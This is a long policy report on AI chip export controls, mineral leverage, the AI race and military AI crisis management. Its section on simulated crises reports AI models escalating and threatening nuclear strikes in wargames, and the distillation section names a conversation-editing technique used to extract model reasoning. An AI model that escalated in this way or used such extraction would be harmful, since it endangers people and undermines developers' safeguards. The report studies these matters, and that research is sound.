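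Malaysia felt the effects before the rule existed. On 13 November, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion). An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity under contract in South-East Asia might never open. That is one person's guess, but a property consultant also said that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to get financing.

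Nobody knows exactly how much of South-East Asia's data-centre capacity serves Chinese companies. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates the share at 32% for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia together, and at more than 45% for Malaysia and Thailand. Her upper bound is 63%, which assumes that every unknown tenant is Chinese. Groups of banks have lent $48 billion to data centres in the region since 2023, and South-East Asian banks provided the largest known share, 31%. US chip controls could therefore affect banks in the region, even those that have never financed chips.

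Malaysia has mostly complied. Its trade minister told data centres to follow the rule, and on 18 November he was still asking Washington to clarify it, as Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company that it suspects of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related companies. Malaysia told operators not to host or serve these companies.

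Governments may accept some export conditions and refuse others, though. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted an American condition that US companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States. He refused any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The United States is Malaysia's largest foreign investor, and China and Singapore tie for second.

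Singapore defended its reputation as a trusted business hub and began reviewing the details with US officials. China objected more strongly. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persists (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

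### China's mineral controls and the truce

China's main leverage is over the supply of raw materials. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium to any country. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. American buyers found ways around the ban, and US antimony imports from Thailand and Mexico jumped in the following months.

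Third countries suffered more in April 2025, when China responded to new US tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths. The requirement applied to every buyer, and China issued licences slowly. Suzuki paused production of a car model in Japan, and several European parts makers shut down production lines, although neither Japan nor Europe had imposed the tariffs. The European Union negotiated with Beijing for faster licences.

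In October 2025 China widened the controls to more rare earths, lithium-battery technology and some industrial diamonds. The new rules would also have covered goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China paused the October measures for a year but kept the April licensing requirements.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to extend their trade truce by two months. China then extended its pause on new rare earth controls to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China has also paused its ban on metal exports to the United States, but that pause has a different deadline, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). An official who tracks only the truce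 could miss it.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2027 | The truce ends, as does China's pause on its October 2025 controls |
| 19 January 2027 | The public comment period on the November US rule closes |
| 27 January 2027 | China's pause on its gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard-material restrictions against the United States ends |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90 days for existing data centres to obtain US licences run out |

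Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the US rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting was warm but left the chip dispute unresolved. The two leaders expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which gives them one more chance to extend the truce in person. American lawmakers could make an extension harder. They want to add several export controls to the annual defence bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026).

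### When cutting off a rival works

The 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, by political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how governments can use trade and finance as weapons when most connections in a network run through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, it also needs agencies and laws that let it use the hub. The article's best-known case is SWIFT, the messaging system for international bank payments, which the United States used to trace terrorist money and to help isolate Iran.

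AI hardware fits the theory well. The November rule uses both effects. It can deny chips to a data centre, and it requires overseas data centres with Chinese customers to identify their users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The theory is better at explaining who can cut off a rival than how the rival will respond. A cut-off hurts only until the target can buy the product elsewhere, rent it, smuggle it, do without it or make its own.

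Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines are the strongest example of a lasting chokepoint. ASML is the only seller, and the machines are very hard to copy because they depend on thousands of specialised suppliers. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling them to China since 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

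Japan's experience with rare earths was different. China cut shipments in 2010 during a dispute over a boat collision, and prices soared. Japanese companies redesigned products to use less of the materials, and the government helped finance Lynas, an Australian miner, as an alternative supplier. Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from about 90% to about 60% over the next decade, although China kept most of the market.

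AI chips fall somewhere in between. Garcia Herrero reports that leading Chinese chips from Huawei and Cambricon still perform 55% to 75% below Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Chinese AI companies also compete with phone and car chipmakers for production capacity at SMIC, China's main advanced chip manufacturer. But renting computing power abroad weakened the ban. She cites an estimate that rented overseas computing power makes up 23% of China's total in 2026, with two-thirds of overseas rental demand going to South-East Asia. If the rented capacity is distributed in the same way as demand, the region supplies about 15% of China's computing power.

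Closing that route will hurt Chinese developers in the short run, but it will also send customers who would have preferred Nvidia to Huawei and Cambricon. A ban speeds up substitutes most when local producers already have a usable product and mainly lack buyers, because sales fund the next version. It helps them less when they lack a machine that nobody will sell them. Washington may therefore get more lasting results from controlling chipmaking machines than from controlling chips, provided that the Netherlands and Japan take part.

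A threat to cut off supplies can work without being carried out. Most of China's October 2025 controls had not yet taken effect when the United States agreed to suspend its ownership rule. In November 2026 Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. But the threat of losing minerals did not prevent every new control. The United States issued its new rule three days after the first meeting of the two countries' Board of Trade, while the truce was still in effect.

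Supporters of chip controls have a serious case. Training the best AI models takes enormous computing power, and so does running them for millions of users or for an army. Limiting a rival's chips therefore limits what it can do with AI, even if its researchers are excellent. China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022, so continued sales would probably not have ended that effort. Supporters see chip rental and smuggling as reasons to tighten the controls. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told colleagues that the old rules gave China "a real tool to sidestep" them through the cloud, and the House passed his bill to cover remote access.

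There is evidence for the first part of this argument. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The effect on the AI race is harder to judge. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026 despite nearly four years of controls, though US officials accuse Chinese companies of catching up partly by copying American models' outputs. Supporters also tend to weigh the security gain to the United States against lost American sales, but they should count the stalled loans in Malaysia too.

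### An exposure check

An official can estimate a country's exposure with a short calculation for each important input. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country buys a component from three suppliers with shares of 70%, 20% and 10%. Squaring the shares and adding them gives a concentration index:

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54

A single supplier would give an index of 1, and three equal suppliers 0.33. The index can understate concentration if suppliers share a source. If the two largest both rely on the same factory in Taiwan, the country depends on one source for 90% of its supply and another for 10%, and the index rises to 0.82. Officials should repeat the calculation at least one step further up the supply chain.

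The index measures dependence but not how long the country could cope. Suppose the country holds 60 days of stock and needs 180 days to replace a supplier. If all deliveries stop, it faces a gap of 120 days. Halving use from the first day makes the stock last 120 days and cuts the gap to 60.

| Invented case, with replacement on day 180 | Stock lasts | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| All deliveries stop, normal use | 60 days | 120 days |
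| All deliveries stop, use halved from day 1 | 120 days | 60 days |
| All deliveries stop, use halved after day 30 | 90 days | 90 days |
| Only the 70% supplier stops, normal use | 86 days | 94 days |
| Only the 70% supplier stops, use halved from day 1 | 300 days | None |

Waiting a month before halving use lengthens the gap by 30 days. In the last case, the remaining suppliers cover 30% of normal needs and the country uses 50%, so it takes only 20% of normal daily needs from stock and does not run out before the replacement arrives. This works only if the remaining suppliers keep delivering, and other customers who are short of supply may outbid the country for their output. It also requires somebody to decide in advance who will go without, for example by having a ministry rank its hospitals, banks and research projects, so that cuts can start on the first day.

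Governments have no stock of cloud services to draw on when access ends, so a ministry that needs 90 days to move its records to another provider would face a 90-day gap. It could shorten that gap considerably by keeping copies of its data outside its current provider and testing a smaller local model.

### Choosing protection

Stockpiles are the quickest way to reduce a gap. If a day's supply of the component in the example costs $1 million, another 120 days of stock would cost $120 million, plus about $6 million a year in interest at 5%. Stocks helped in 2022, when the war in Ukraine shut down two companies that supplied about half of the neon used in chipmaking. Chipmakers had built reserves and found other sources after an earlier price spike, and most kept running. Stockpiling suits metals and gases much better than AI chips, which newer models soon outperform. It can also cause the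 shortage it is meant to prevent if many countries buy at once.

A second supplier can protect a country for longer than a stockpile, but somebody has to keep it in business when supply is normal. Japan's backing for Lynas began in 2011 with $250 million and took years to pay off. Even then, Lynas depended on processing in China for some of the scarcer rare earths. A buyer should ask how much more a second supplier could deliver in the first two months of a disruption, because one already at full capacity would be little help.

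Domestic production takes the longest and usually costs the most. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, with up to $6.6 billion in US grants. At first, TSMC sent AI chips made there back to Taiwan for packaging, so their production still depended on Taiwan. Low prices can ruin a domestic producer. Molycorp reopened a rare-earth mine at Mountain Pass, California, during the boom that followed the 2010 dispute, and went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell. When the US government backed the mine's new owner in 2025, it guaranteed a minimum price for ten years, nearly double the market price at the time. Few small countries can afford such support for more than one or two inputs.

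Shared early warning is much cheaper. Fourteen Indo-Pacific countries, including the United States and all four South-East Asian countries named in the November rule, negotiated a supply agreement that came into force in 2024. A member facing a shortage can call an emergency meeting through the agreement's crisis network. This helps when an earthquake closes a factory, but less so when a member causes the disruption and wants to keep its plans secret. Leaked warnings can also set off hoarding.

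A government may be willing to share information about chip imports but not have it. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reports that Malaysia asked Washington who was importing Nvidia's chips because its own authorities had no proper records and could not enforce the controls without them. Malaysia is also considering a law to monitor how data centres use chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Such records would help Malaysia measure its own exposure to supply disruption as well as catch smugglers.

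Consulting allies before imposing export controls can prevent damage, not just warn them of it. The United States imposed its October 2022 controls alone, then persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking machines as well. The Dutch and Japanese governments had time to write their own rules and shield some existing business. But consultation also gives the target country time to prepare. Chinese customers rushed to buy before the Dutch rules took full effect, and China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2023. US law exempts these export rules from the usual requirement to give notice and invite comments first, so allies who want to be consulted need a political promise. Some bills before the US Senate would instead compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls.

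In a guaranteed-access bargain, a country promises to keep chips secure and the supplier's government promises to allow their export. The United States created such a scheme for data centres in October 2024. An approved foreign data centre could receive chips under one general authorisation instead of applying for each shipment, if its host country assured the US government that the technology would be safe (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The centre also had to meet strict physical security and cybersecurity standards. In November 2025 the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting conditions.

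To get access, the buyer lets a foreign government inspect its facilities and influence its choice of customers. It can still lose that access if one local company diverts chips, or if the supplier's government changes its mind. The AI Diffusion Rule offered wider access to countries that accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Washington abandoned the rule four months later. A data centre takes years to recover its cost, so a host country should ask for a notice period at least as long as it needs to find another supplier. In the invented example, that would be 180 days, twice what the November rule gives existing data centres.

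## Keeping AI rivalry from turning into a security crisis

Governments that restrict chips or minerals usually say they are protecting themselves. A rival may see the restrictions as preparation for something worse, and its response can leave both countries less safe. Other governments have little say in this, although a clash between the United States and China could block shipping routes and cut off the Taiwanese chips that much of the world depends on.

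### How protection comes to look like a threat

Political scientists call this pattern the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950. A state with no plans to attack anyone improves its defences. A neighbour that can't be sure of its intentions does the same, and the first state concludes that it was right to worry. In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a Brookings publication with replies from American and Chinese experts, the Chinese scholar Xiao Qian argues that AI competition between the United States and China has many features of the dilemma. No binding global treaty covers AI, each government doubts the other's intentions, and each has become more suspicious as the other has tried to secure its position.

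The chip dispute shows how this happens in AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing limits. But in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, calls China "our foremost enemy" and says the rule will protect America's lead in the AI race. Xiao writes that China regards such controls as attempts to contain its AI development. The controls give Beijing more reason to pay for its own chips and Chinese companies more reason to look for other ways to keep up, which gives Washington new grounds for alarm when those companies succeed.

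Armed forces face the same problem. AI already helps to run uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines, and supports targeting decisions, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). A navy might buy uncrewed boats only to watch its own coast, but its neighbour has to plan for the possibility that they will attack. The dilemma is milder when outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who replied to Sisson, explains that this is hard with AI because the same software can serve military and civilian purposes, and an observer can seldom tell whether a drone uses AI. A software update could also change what a thousand drones can do without changing their appearance.

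The security dilemma explains a rivalry well only if both sides mainly want to be safe. If one wants to dominate the other, reassurance may give it an advantage. Governments rarely know for certain which kind of rival they face, so the safest first measures are those that would do them little harm even if the rival turned out to be hostile.

### A race in which information adds to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how rivalry can lead developers to take less care. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with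 probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/*µ*. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. With *n* equally matched teams, this costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

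*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less care. A higher *µ* means more care, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

The table gives the chance of disaster for *µ* = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
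|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing about one another's progress or their own. If they all know every team's capability, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.1, its safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If neither of two teams knew how close the race was, both would choose a safety level of 0.5. A large known lead allows more care, but with two teams the average lead is only a third.

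Parts of the model fit today's competition. A few companies build the leading AI models, the best Chinese models have come close to the American ones, and politicians talk openly about winning. Published test scores also show roughly who is ahead, so the competition resembles the last column of the table more than the first.

Other parts of the model fit less well. It has one race and one winner, whereas companies release one AI system after another and can correct some of their mistakes. Its teams have independent capabilities, while real followers can learn from the leader. It also treats each team as a single decision-maker, but the US government does not choose how careful each American company is, and a company may worry more about a competitor in the same city than about one in China. Most countries have no team in the race, and the model leaves out the harm a disaster would do to them.

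The result about information applies only to teams' knowledge of who is ahead. It is not a reason to hide an accident from a rival or to keep quiet about how a laboratory tests its models. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects to reduce enmity, and they warn that secrecy can hinder this. Governments could act on both the result and these recommendations by exchanging safety methods while saying less about how close the race is.

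### From a faulty sensor to a clash

Sisson divides a military AI crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis can begin with a technical failure, such as an ordinary error, an error nobody can explain or a distorted signal. It can also begin when a government or its forces use an AI system to disrupt or destroy something, on purpose, by accident or without authority. For example, a crisis could arise when an uncrewed patrol boat meets a foreign coastguard ship in disputed waters.

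| Phase | What happens | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Glare on a sensor leads the boat's AI to classify the ship's turn as an attack | Testing in bad light and rough seas |
| Action | The boat jams the ship's radar and cuts across its bow | A rule that a person must approve any jamming, and a minimum distance |
| Effect | The vessels collide and two sailors die | Joint rescue and a quick explanation |
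| Response | The ship's government sends warships and armed drones | Time to examine the boat's records before deciding |

The coastguard crew can't tell from the boat's actions whether it had a software fault or was ordered to attack. The boat's owner may not know the reason for days, and an early claim that it was a fault will sound like an excuse. The response is dangerous because it brings more armed systems into the area, including AI systems that can also fail.

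Sun Chenghao, another Chinese participant in the exchange, proposes keeping detailed logs of AI errors and setting up crisis channels that can carry technical proof of whether an act was deliberate or a failure. These measures would help only if the harmed country trusted the logs, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on the logs' format and on how to protect them from tampering.

There is no accepted way to estimate how likely such a crisis is. Sisson suggests that governments could instead count the foreseeable ways each type of system might cause one, or start with the systems closest to military use. Sun would deal with nearly ready systems first and monitor the rest. That seems sensible for a small defence ministry, which can find out what its neighbours are buying more easily than it can calculate the odds of an accident.

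### Evidence from simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test what AI models do when they play a national leader or advise one. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players simultaneously announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that player that the change was an accident.

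Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever made a concession or withdrew. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against the other models but 75% of those with a deadline. An AI system that appears restrained in a test without a deadline might therefore behave differently in an emergency.

*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) reports that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. Payne's own summary, quoted by Belshaw in *It's so over*, goes further, stating that the models used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost all games and threatened strategic nuclear use in three-quarters. Because threatening a nuclear strike is very different from carrying one out, anyone who quotes the 95% figure should say which it refers to.

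The rates look much lower in a study that asked for one decision at a time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) turned 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by varying the country involved and some of the wording. Eight models answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about conflict escalation, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

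The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because a small risk in each decision can add up over a long crisis. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing on each turn. If each choice had a 10% chance of being nuclear, and the choices were independent, about 97% of games would include at least one nuclear choice. This is only a rough calculation, since real choices in a crisis affect one another.

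For a government that uses AI advice, inconsistency may be a more immediate problem than aggression. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of Jensen and colleagues' conflict-escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three chose them more often when the prompt added that the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. A frightened staff officer could easily add such details. Asking the same question several times in different words would at least show the officer how much the answer varied.

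These experiments are artificial. Payne's games always produced a winner, and some of his scenarios made backing down costly, which may have encouraged aggression. The benchmark limited models to a fixed list of choices. Both studies tested models available by early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. Many such studies also don't compare models with people. Payne describes an earlier US–China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues that did, in which the models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts.

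There is also little public research evaluating AI for foreign-policy decisions. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* screened 79,954 papers and found only 12 that came close. It also points out that allied governments may buy AI from the same supplier, in which case allies reaching the same conclusion would be a weak check on whether it is right.

### The distillation dispute

Competition can also create grievances without any military contact. One arises from distillation, which means training an AI model on the answers of a more capable one. Developers in many countries do this, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that it is not illegal. The dispute is about Chinese companies using American models in ways the owners' terms forbid.

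The accusations grew more official over two years. Just Security, a US law and policy journal, traces them to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. OpenAI and Anthropic made public accusations early in 2026, and the US government made one that April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory against six companies, which CyberScoop lists as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

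According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory described which American models each company had targeted and how the company had disguised its requests. It also called distillation the core of the companies' AI strategy. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

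China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and defended distillation as common practice, saying that American companies had distilled Chinese models too (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). It thus disputed both what happened and whether it was wrong. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but offered to discuss AI risks.

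The claim that the practice is widespread looks fairly strong. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. The claim about what the Chinese government knows is harder for outsiders to judge. The American companies that made similar accusations compete with the companies they accused.

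Each side's protective steps have fed the dispute. US chip controls made distillation more attractive because it can save computing power. American companies then strengthened their safeguards. In October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that had helped them extract its models' reasoning, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November the new US rule restricted rented computing power as well.

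*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites anonymous sources who said that better safeguards had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model. They also said that Moonshot, which usually puts out a major release every six months, could take a year or more between releases if it lost all overseas computing access. Those delays would also affect people in other countries who rely on cheap Chinese models.

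The two governments can still treat the matter as commercial. Zhou reports that, as of October, the United States had not blacklisted any of the accused companies over distillation. Companies can close accounts, limit suspicious use and sue users who break their terms. The two governments could agree on what counts as unauthorised access even if they still disagree about past conduct. Compromise becomes harder once security agencies describe the conduct as malicious, because it can then look like giving in to an attack.

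### Making rivals more predictable

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as giving advance notice, that rivals take to make their conduct more predictable without limiting their forces. It can therefore work between governments that do not intend to give up weapons or slow their AI programmes.

Human control over nuclear weapons is the clearest point of agreement so far. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* reports that they also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, but the White House's account of the meeting contains no such promise. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have made some commitment to human control.

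These statements cover only the final decision, so an AI system might still sort satellite warnings or choose which options a president sees. Sun warns that the person in charge often does little more than give formal approval. The commitment would mean more if it guaranteed that person enough time and evidence to reject the system's advice. Kahl would also have each side promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and communications. Outsiders would struggle to verify either promise, though both governments have strong reasons of their own to keep them.

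Rules for encounters at sea have a better record. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. In 1972 the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required ships to keep clear of one another and give warning of dangerous activities, and banned simulated attacks. The two navies also met regularly to discuss violations. By 1990 Britain, West Germany, France, Italy and Canada had similar agreements with the Soviet Union, so medium-sized countries need not wait for the largest powers.

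The 1972 rules relied on captains who could see and signal to each other. Uncrewed craft have no captain aboard, and their owners may not admit that AI controls them. New rules should therefore apply to what a craft does, whether a person or AI is steering. For example, states could agree on minimum distances, a ban on aiming weapons and a radio frequency on which a human operator must answer. Kahl proposes requiring a person to approve any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as when one side's ships follow the other's. Kahl's rule depends more on trust, because other ships can check whether a boat keeps its distance but not who approved a shot.

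Advance notice can stop a rival from mistaking an exercise for an attack. Kahl suggests notifying the other side of exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, and sharing the safety lessons afterwards. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Notice lets a rival know when to watch, but a large drone exercise is hard to hide anyway. Notice of a large AI training run is riskier because it reveals progress to the other side, which could intensify the race as Armstrong and colleagues describe.

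Unofficial dialogues let experts discuss subjects that governments are avoiding. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held one on AI and national security since 2019. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the two teams saw a need for parallel American and Chinese glossaries so that each side would know what the other meant. Two navies could not enforce a rule on "autonomous" boats, for example, if they understood the word differently. The participants can't commit their governments, and nobody has shown that the talks have prevented a crisis. They are worth keeping mainly because they are inexpensive and can continue when official meetings stop. The two governments held an official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and by September 2026 their leaders had agreed to hold another.

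Joint research can go further if the partners choose the subject carefully. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* compares four areas and rates the first two in the table as easier to cooperate on than the others.

| Area | Example | Main danger | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about a rival's hardware, or a partner builds in a way to cheat | Develop the tools openly and pay outsiders to find flaws |
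| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments steer the standards towards their own interests | Write down practices that both sides already know |
| Shared infrastructure | A joint computing centre for safety research | A partner tampers with it or uses it for harmful work | Share general testing software instead |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks | The tests expose secrets or show how to get more out of a model | Start with harmless subjects such as false or biased answers |

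Evaluations can be dangerous because a method for testing a model's limits can also make the model more capable. For example, researchers found that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their answers on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products.

### Secrets and lost speed

Kahl supports confidence-building but takes the risk of leaks seriously. To check an agreement on military AI, each side might need to see systems that the other wants to hide. Each might also fear that the other is using inspections to spy.

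Governments can reduce this risk by deciding exactly what they will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of limited resolution, and they could inspect the aircraft first. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, which it could do because the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Kahl proposes a similar approach for AI, in which the two sides would exchange testing principles and documents but no code. These methods don't make spying impossible, but a rival would learn less from them than from open access to a laboratory.

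Restraint may also put the more careful side at a disadvantage. One question raised in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign-policy publication, is whether policymakers should accept stricter standards when AI could give an opponent a decisive advantage in war. The worry is reasonable in fast combat, where a drone that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Kahl limits his proposed rule on human approval to peacetime and routine encounters, where a few minutes' delay does little harm and a mistaken shot could start a war. A government that would keep its nuclear weapons under human control anyway loses almost nothing by promising to do so.

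The objection applies much more strongly to limits on AI development. In the racing model, a team that takes more care on its own is less likely to win, so a less careful rival may build the first powerful AI. A government that asks its companies to slow down therefore needs some assurance that companies abroad will do the same, which today's verification methods can't provide. Advance notice and rules at sea don't have to wait for better verification. A country can offer them for one year at a time and renew them only if its rival has kept to them.

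## Telling other countries about dangerous AI capabilities and security flaws

Not knowing about a flaw in its software doesn't make a hospital safer, although rivals may be safer if they know less about each other's progress in AI. A company or government that finds such a flaw, or learns that a new AI model can find thousands of them, has to decide whom to tell. The people it tells can help fix the flaws, but they can also leak the information or exploit it. Countries that aren't told remain exposed.

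### How researchers disclose ordinary flaws

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately. Both keep the flaw secret for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the maker prepares a fix. The finder then publishes the flaw. The deadline stops the maker from putting off the fix indefinitely.

| Who sets the rule | Usual limit on secrecy |
|---|---|
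| CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for reports | 45 days |
| Project Zero, Google's team of flaw-hunters | 90 days, plus 30 for users to update if the maker repairs the flaw in time |
| Private mailing list for Linux distributors | 14 days |

Project Zero shortens its 90-day deadline to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Since July 2025, it has also publicly announced the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details.

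People who find a security flaw usually tell the product's maker first, because only the maker can fix it. There is no set point at which governments are told. In 2017 Intel learned of serious flaws in its processors and told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. The US government's cyber emergency team learned of the flaws only when the news broke in January 2018.

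Estonia had a worse experience, losing more than six months in which it could have prepared for a security flaw in its identity cards. In February 2017, researchers told the German chipmaker Infineon about a weakness in the encryption keys its chips produced. About 760,000 Estonian identity cards, which people used to sign contracts and access public services, contained those chips. The researchers told the Estonian government on 30 August, and in November the government suspended the cards' digital certificates until their owners updated them.

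Some governments have since passed laws requiring makers of digital products to tell them about security flaws. China has required makers since 2021 to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours, and critics fear that its intelligence services can use the reports before fixes are ready. Since September 2026, the European Union has required makers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Neither law guarantees a warning to countries it doesn't cover, and the European deadline doesn't apply to flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

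### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to offer it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

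All eleven launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. A fix to Windows or Linux also protects users abroad, so the partners' location matters more for software they don't make, such as a European hospital's records system or the programs an Indian bank has written for itself. JPMorgan could search its own systems for security flaws, but most of its foreign competitors could not.

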